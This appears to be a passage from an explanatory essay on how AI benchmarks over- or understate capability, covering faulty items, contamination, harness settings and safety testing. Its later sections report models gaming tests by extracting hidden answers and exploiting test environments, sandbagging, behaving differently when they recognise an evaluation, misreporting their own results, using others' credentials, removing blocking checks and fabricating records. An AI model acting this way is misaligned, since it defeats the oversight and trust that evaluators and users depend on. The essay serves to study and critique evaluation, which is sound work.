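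Wrong labels make matters worse. Suppose 4% of the items have random labels and each item has two possible answers. A model will be wrong on about half of the randomly labelled items, or 2% of all items. If it is wrong on only 1% of the rest, two thirds of its errors, which fill the next round, come from the randomly labelled 4%. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, such items become a substantial part of the mixture. Label checks are a direct defence that the theory leaves out. Wallace and colleagues, for example, required three out of three or four out of five workers to agree.

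A more elaborate design reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it needs nine rounds of data collection instead of three. It runs the three-round process three times in sequence, gives each later run the mistakes of the earlier votes, and then takes a vote of the three results. Shirali and colleagues doubt that deeper versions would be practical, and they know of no real project with more than 20 rounds.

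The theory is consistent with the steady gains Wallace and colleagues saw. They compared adversarial data with ordinary data in one setting, used the latest model instead of a vote, and stopped when accuracy on their validation sets began to level off.

### Which remedy fixes which failure

High scores on static benchmarks misled people for several separate reasons, and no single remedy deals with them all.

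| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Larger static tests with better-checked labels | Wrong labels, differences too small to measure | Artifacts, if workers write items in the old way; contamination after release |
| Expert edits, such as contrast sets | Shortcuts that experts suspect | Weaknesses nobody thought of |
| Rotating adversarial rounds | Saturation, unsuspected weaknesses | Unfair rankings, missing skills |
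| Periodic adversarial contests | Unsuspected weaknesses, unfair selection | Results only now and then |
| Tests that a program generates | Saturation, memorised items | Artificial language, narrow subject |
| Regularly renewed questions | Contamination | Comparisons between editions |
| Live voting by users | Fixed questions, artificial requests | Voters' preferences in place of correctness |

Bowman and Dahl prefer to improve static tests, though they acknowledge the difficulties. Experts who write whole tests tend to choose phenomena they already study. Real search queries avoid that problem, but people only ask a product what they think it can answer. Bowman and Dahl therefore favour crowdworkers with expert help. Workers on OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset, were paid a bonus for avoiding overused words and constructions, which significantly improved the quality of the data while leaving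 them free to invent their own examples.

They also see a place for adversarial work in contests, where people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each. This avoids the problem in the two-model example because each system faces its own attacks rather than a test made of another system's mistakes. Developers would still need an ordinary benchmark for everyday use, since a contest takes too much labour to run after every change to a model.

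New items can also come from programs instead of people. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) builds on bAbI, a set of short machine-written stories about people who move around and pick things up. Models answered more than 99% of bAbI's questions correctly. *Dyna-bAbI* uses an adjustable generator to combine skills that bAbI had tested separately, such as keeping track of an object and working out whom "he" refers to. Accuracy fell by 30 to 50 points for pretrained models and by 50 to 80 for models designed for bAbI. More varied training stories helped far more than simply adding questions, but accuracy on the complex combinations stayed below 70%.

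Nobody selected these items based on a particular model's errors, so the new tests don't target any one model. They also ranked models much as SQuAD does, which the original bAbI did not, so they are a better guide for developers. However, stories from a tiny simulated world can't test most of what reading involves. The models tested date from 2021, and newer ones may well do better.

Today's most widely used fresh tests also aren't written to fool a particular model. LiveBench, which opened in 2024, regularly adds questions based on recent material and scores only answers that a program can check. A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training ended. But models can still use the same shortcuts on new questions of the same kind, just as the rebuilt SQuAD test probably kept the original's artifacts.

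Chatbot Arena instead relies on visitors, who type any request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. The requests are always new and come from people who want an answer, which neither SQuAD nor Dynabench could offer. But the votes measure what people like, so a confident wrong answer can win. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the ranking also favoured a few large developers, which could test several unpublished versions of a model and release only the best score. Fresh questions don't prevent this inflation, which comes from picking the best of many attempts.

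## Do today's frontier capability benchmarks overstate progress in the same way?

The same problem only partly affects frontier capability benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare their most advanced models. Some of the old causes still push scores too high, but faulty items and restrictive test conditions now often push them too low. The strongest models have also solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, which a model can't do by picking up test writers' habits.

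| Source of error | 2018–2021 | 2025–2026 | Effect on current scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Models learned crowdworkers' habits | Models find hidden tests or answers | Too high |
| Contamination | Unlikely on SQuAD, whose test questions were secret | Models recall published solutions | Too high |
| Faulty items | Wrong labels lowered human scores | Wrong answers and unfair tests lower model scores | Mostly too low |
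| Test conditions | People had little practice | Software around the model limits its memory | Often too low |
| Narrow tasks | Only Wikipedia passages in SQuAD | Mostly well-specified tasks with checkable answers | Too high as a guide to ordinary work |

### Contamination

Unlike adaptive overfitting, contamination (test items or their answers in a model's training data) can inflate a score the first time a developer runs the test.

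One way to detect overstated scores is to write new items of the same kind and compare the results. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by writing GSM1k, about a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the method still works if the new items are as hard as the old ones.

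Researchers can also check whether a model can recite the test. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a real fault or missing feature and the code as it was before programmers fixed it, and must change the code so that it passes tests it cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's description, tests and reference solution, and had it question three other models over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much of the problem or solution those models reproduced, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed it to them.

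All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and solution when given only the problem's ID.

OpenAI does not report how many problems the models could recall, so this test proves exposure but does not measure how much it raised the scores. GPT-5.2's results give a rough idea. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests use a setting that the description does not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced that setting. If recall explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score. The true figure could be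 lower if some were good guesses, or higher if recall also helped on fair problems.

Keeping questions secret gives less protection than it did for SQuAD, because testers now often send questions to a model on its developer's servers, where the developer can read them. In October 2026 a commentator called Binkg suggested that the company MiniMax had collected questions from a benchmark in this way, according to TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa*. The benchmark has about 6,000 questions, of which 600 are public.

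Binkg changed one of the public questions slightly so that it had a different correct answer. Every other model reportedly answered the new version correctly, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave the answer to the original. This is a contrast set with a single item. The result suggests that the model had memorised the original question. That question was public, so the result is not evidence that the private questions had leaked.

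### Faulty items and which way they push the score

SWE-bench Verified also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI asked at least six engineers to review each of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

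These 82 or so problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for much of the remaining 19 points. The audit was unlikely to find tests so lenient that they accept wrong solutions, because models tend to pass problems with such tests and OpenAI reviewed only problems that o3 often failed.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

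Three of the four main faults lower scores: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, and misleading descriptions. The fourth, tests that check too little, raises scores. It was the most common complaint for 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Roughly another 23% to 25% of the tasks have faults that should make a good solution fail.

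A model that failed every task reviewers considered unfair could score at most about 77%, but the best score was 80.3%, so some model must have passed some of those tasks. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or known the original solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months is hard to interpret because the benchmark has large errors, some that raise scores and others that lower them.

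The errors in FrontierMath mostly lowered scores. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, develops with OpenAI's support. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A correction in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts.

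Developers don't normally train models on FrontierMath's reference answers, so a model can't benefit from errors in them, as it might have done on SuperGLUE. When a reference answer is wrong, a correct solution is marked as a mistake.

Physics tests seem to have the same problem. The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports on a 2026 preprint by researchers at Yale and elsewhere, who reviewed 250 answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong. Only 12 contained a real physics error. One model's score on the CritPt benchmark went from about 32% to 94.4%, but the two figures are not comparable. The second covers only the 54 problems the researchers kept, and it is a "pass@4" score, which usually means one success in four attempts is enough.

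*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail. The organisers would publish audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the items known to be sound. The second score would be the most useful part, because it would show directly how far faulty items had moved a result.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

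ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. Models receive credit for finishing and for using few actions compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, ran GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses, which are the software and settings through which a model takes a test. In September 2026, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave a result for each.

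| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condense long histories.

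OpenAI had argued for this approach two months earlier, after its older model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

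The low score therefore understated what Sol could do in OpenAI's own products, which use both settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The Provider Adapter score is useful to customers who want to know what a product can do, but comparing models from different companies requires the standard score.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness with Sol's 7.8%. That is still an eightfold gain, so the change of harness explains only part of the improvement.

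ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. But it admits it was wrong to predict that models would need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For each model, it then fits a curve to the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

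p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long a model works. The people METR times on these tasks also lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a professional's full day of work.

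The method becomes unstable when a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks. Suppose β is 1 and the longest tasks take people eight hours. A model that succeeds on 90% of them has a horizon of 8 × 9 = 72 hours, and one that succeeds on 95% has a horizon of 8 × 19 = 152 hours. The difference of five percentage points, which may come from only a few attempts, more than doubles the estimated horizon. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

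This problem combined with a new one in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

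| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for finding the answer without doing the work. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

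This kind of cheating resembles the shortcuts of 2019, since the model gets credit without using the intended skill. BERT learned its shortcuts from patterns in the training items, though, while Sol found its own during the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, puts the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. Because models cheat at different rates, undetected cheating could change their ranking as well as their scores.

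In November 2026, METR researchers published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Problems that nobody had solved

Benchmarks of unsolved problems avoid several of these errors. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

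Models couldn't have learned solutions to these conjectures in training, because none existed. The conjectures also have no reference answers that could be wrong, although a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean could still change the problem. Once someone publishes a solution, Epoch AI can drop that conjecture when testing models whose training ended after publication.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, which each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then spent over $220,000 on further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved three more conjectures, two of them in only one of three attempts. A single attempt on a fixed budget can therefore understate what a model can do.

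Requiring proofs in Lean can also hide a model's ability. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's problems, its proof in ordinary mathematical language took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a known result that the paper could cite.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are dramatically changing how mathematicians do research. In 2019, no one could point to a comparable achievement to support language models' high scores on GLUE.

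The same results also show that a high score can still mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI describes as research-level mathematics. Someone who took that description literally would expect the model to score far higher than its 3% on open problems. The Lean requirement and the budget explain part of the gap, but it is also easier to answer a question whose answer an expert already knows than to settle one that has defeated experts.

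### Forecasts and ordinary work

Forecasters have also underestimated recent models. *Think Fast* predicted that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks.

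A missed forecast is weaker evidence of real ability than the Erdős results, because it shows that scores rose faster than expected but not why. Scores on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE also rose faster than expected, and they still overstated what the models understood.

Data from ordinary work suggest that benchmarks still overstate how useful models are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

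Some of that gap comes from how people measured the tasks. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Adjusting for a full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The rest could reflect the messiness of real work, as METR's own studies suggest. They found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

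Software can check solutions to the Erdős problems, which are extremely hard, but it can't check most scientific work in the same way. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in areas such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the experts who supplied the problems, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the systems described work they had not done. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine, also judged the papers. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so the count of 114 is approximate.

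## What does the lesson mean for safety tests?

A capability test measures how well a model usually does, while a safety test is often meant to find out whether the model ever does something harmful, or could if someone tried hard enough to make it. A good score may not rule that out. Trusting SQuAD scores too much led people to overrate models' reading ability, but trusting a safety test too much could lead them to release a model that can cause the harm they believe they have ruled out.

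Some safety tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Others check how a model tends to behave, for example whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) heeds a warning it comes across. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on such tests, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts.

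### Average cases and worst cases

A benchmark score supports an average-case claim, which is a claim about how often a model succeeds on items from some source. A worst-case claim is that no input of a certain kind makes the model fail. A thousand successes are good evidence for an average-case claim, but they can't prove a worst-case claim, and a single failure disproves it.

Getting 99% of answers right would be an extremely good result on GLUE, but a model that refuses 99% of requests for dangerous instructions would still answer about 100 of every 10,000.

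Rare weaknesses are also easy to miss in a random sample. A model that failed only on the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule in MNLI's training data would have about a 50% chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen items. In ten million uses with the same mix of items, it would fail more than 6,000 times.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

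(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If a model completes about 1,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would have no failures. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
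|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 30 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. Lowering the limit to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

Even this limit holds only if the trials are independent and the scoring catches every failure. Trials are often not independent, because testers write many variations of a few scenarios, much as SQuAD's workers wrote several questions on each paragraph. In the extreme case, 100 variations on each of ten scenarios count as only ten trials, and the limit rises to 26%. If the trials are independent but the scoring catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

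The third assumption is the hardest to meet. Like the margin of error on a SQuAD score, the calculation covers only inputs from the same source as the test items. People who want to misuse a model look for requests that work rather than sending a random sample of ordinary ones, so their success rate can be far above 0.3% even if the calculation is correct for everyone else.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model they are testing, which lets them find failures that a fixed set of items misses. This resembles rotating adversarial evaluation, but that method's unfair rankings matter less here, because a safety team doesn't need to rank models to find out whether a serious failure exists.

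Finding no faults is weaker evidence than finding one. Bengio and colleagues point out that risks aren't necessarily low just because none were identified, since red teams with little access or few resources often miss faults. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds they have. Like CheckList, red-teaming doesn't measure how often a failure would occur in ordinary use.

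### When a low score is the worrying one

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring, but it may come from weak testing instead of weak ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. If poor settings lowered a model's score on a cyberattack test in the same way, the model would look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that outside groups have reportedly built software around some models and found greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured.

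A model may also underperform without any fault in the software. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Evaluators call this sandbagging. GLUE did not have this problem, because BERT's answers did not depend on the consequences of its score.

Someone who claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore has to argue that nobody could get much more out of it than the testers did. Some developers no longer try to make this argument. Anthropic added stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, although its tests had found no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

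### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Inflated scores can also mislead in safety testing, most clearly in biology. Language models do very well on written biology tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. If a score like that measured how much a model helps in practice, beginners with access to o3 should do much better in a laboratory than beginners without it.

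*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The researchers had chosen these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

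| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core tasks, researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The models did not produce a significant gain on the core tasks or on any single task. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

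After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a lower chance of success, no effect and more than a doubling. People with language models also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, they reached the step more often than the other group did.

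Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some practical skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task, so more use would probably not have closed the gap.

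The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much mid-2025 models helped beginners in a laboratory, but poor evidence that such models are safe. A safety decision depends more on the upper end of the interval than on the average, and on people more skilled or determined than these volunteers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may help more, and other studies have mixed results. Bengio and colleagues describe one trial, published by Anthropic, in which a model gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, but earlier studies, often small, found little or no effect.

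### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was not a problem for the older benchmarks. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it behaves with real users, so its score may not predict its behaviour in later use, even if the test items are a perfect sample of that use.

Evaluation awareness has grown quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’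 safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

Counting mentions misses models that recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly, using up to five questions about each of 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, such as whether the record looked like part of a benchmark. They then measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use, counting ties as half. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three families of closed models (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest did best.

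These scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since the question raises the possibility of a test. They also don't show whether a model acts on what it notices. Part of the signal came from writing style, because every model rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The evidence on behaviour is mixed, even on the direction of the effect. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. The gaps on a test of whether agents respect warnings ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos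 de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

The models' reasoning stated that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Success also rose when Hsu and Arnesen told models the right purpose and fell when they told them the wrong one. The tests match the real cases only approximately, so the size of the gap between them is less certain than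 the effect of the stated purpose.

An informal experiment found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

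Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's other environments, which at first made it look unusually honest. But it misreported numbers from its own solutions and cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice collected the results in a couple of days and calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who tested only with obvious temptations would have been badly misled.

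*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes measurements that Anthropic published on its own models. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge model decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge model found this in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit results up or down.

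Other research suggests the effect is often small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But it also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. Since the effect differs between models and between tests, a developer has to measure it for each new model instead of applying a standard correction.

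### From tests before release to behaviour in use

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real behaviour the evaluation gap, and conclude that tests before release often fail to predict how models behave in use. Evaluation awareness is only one cause of this gap. They cite a study in which training models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories, but the models' benchmark scores stayed about the same. In the terms of the SQuAD studies, this is a distribution gap, and for safety tests its size is often unknown until people use the model.

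One response is to make the test as similar to real use as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers tested models in simulated real use before release and later compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did. Models suspected a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use.

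Simulations based on past conversations cover the average case much better than the worst case. They can't include requests that nobody has made yet, and a clean run is still subject to the 3/n limit. They may also need to be constantly updated, since OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Even when the conversations are real and anonymised, a model may be able to tell it is being tested if the simulated answers from software tools are inconsistent.

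OpenAI therefore also gives AI agents a large computing budget to search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, and making up records without telling the user.
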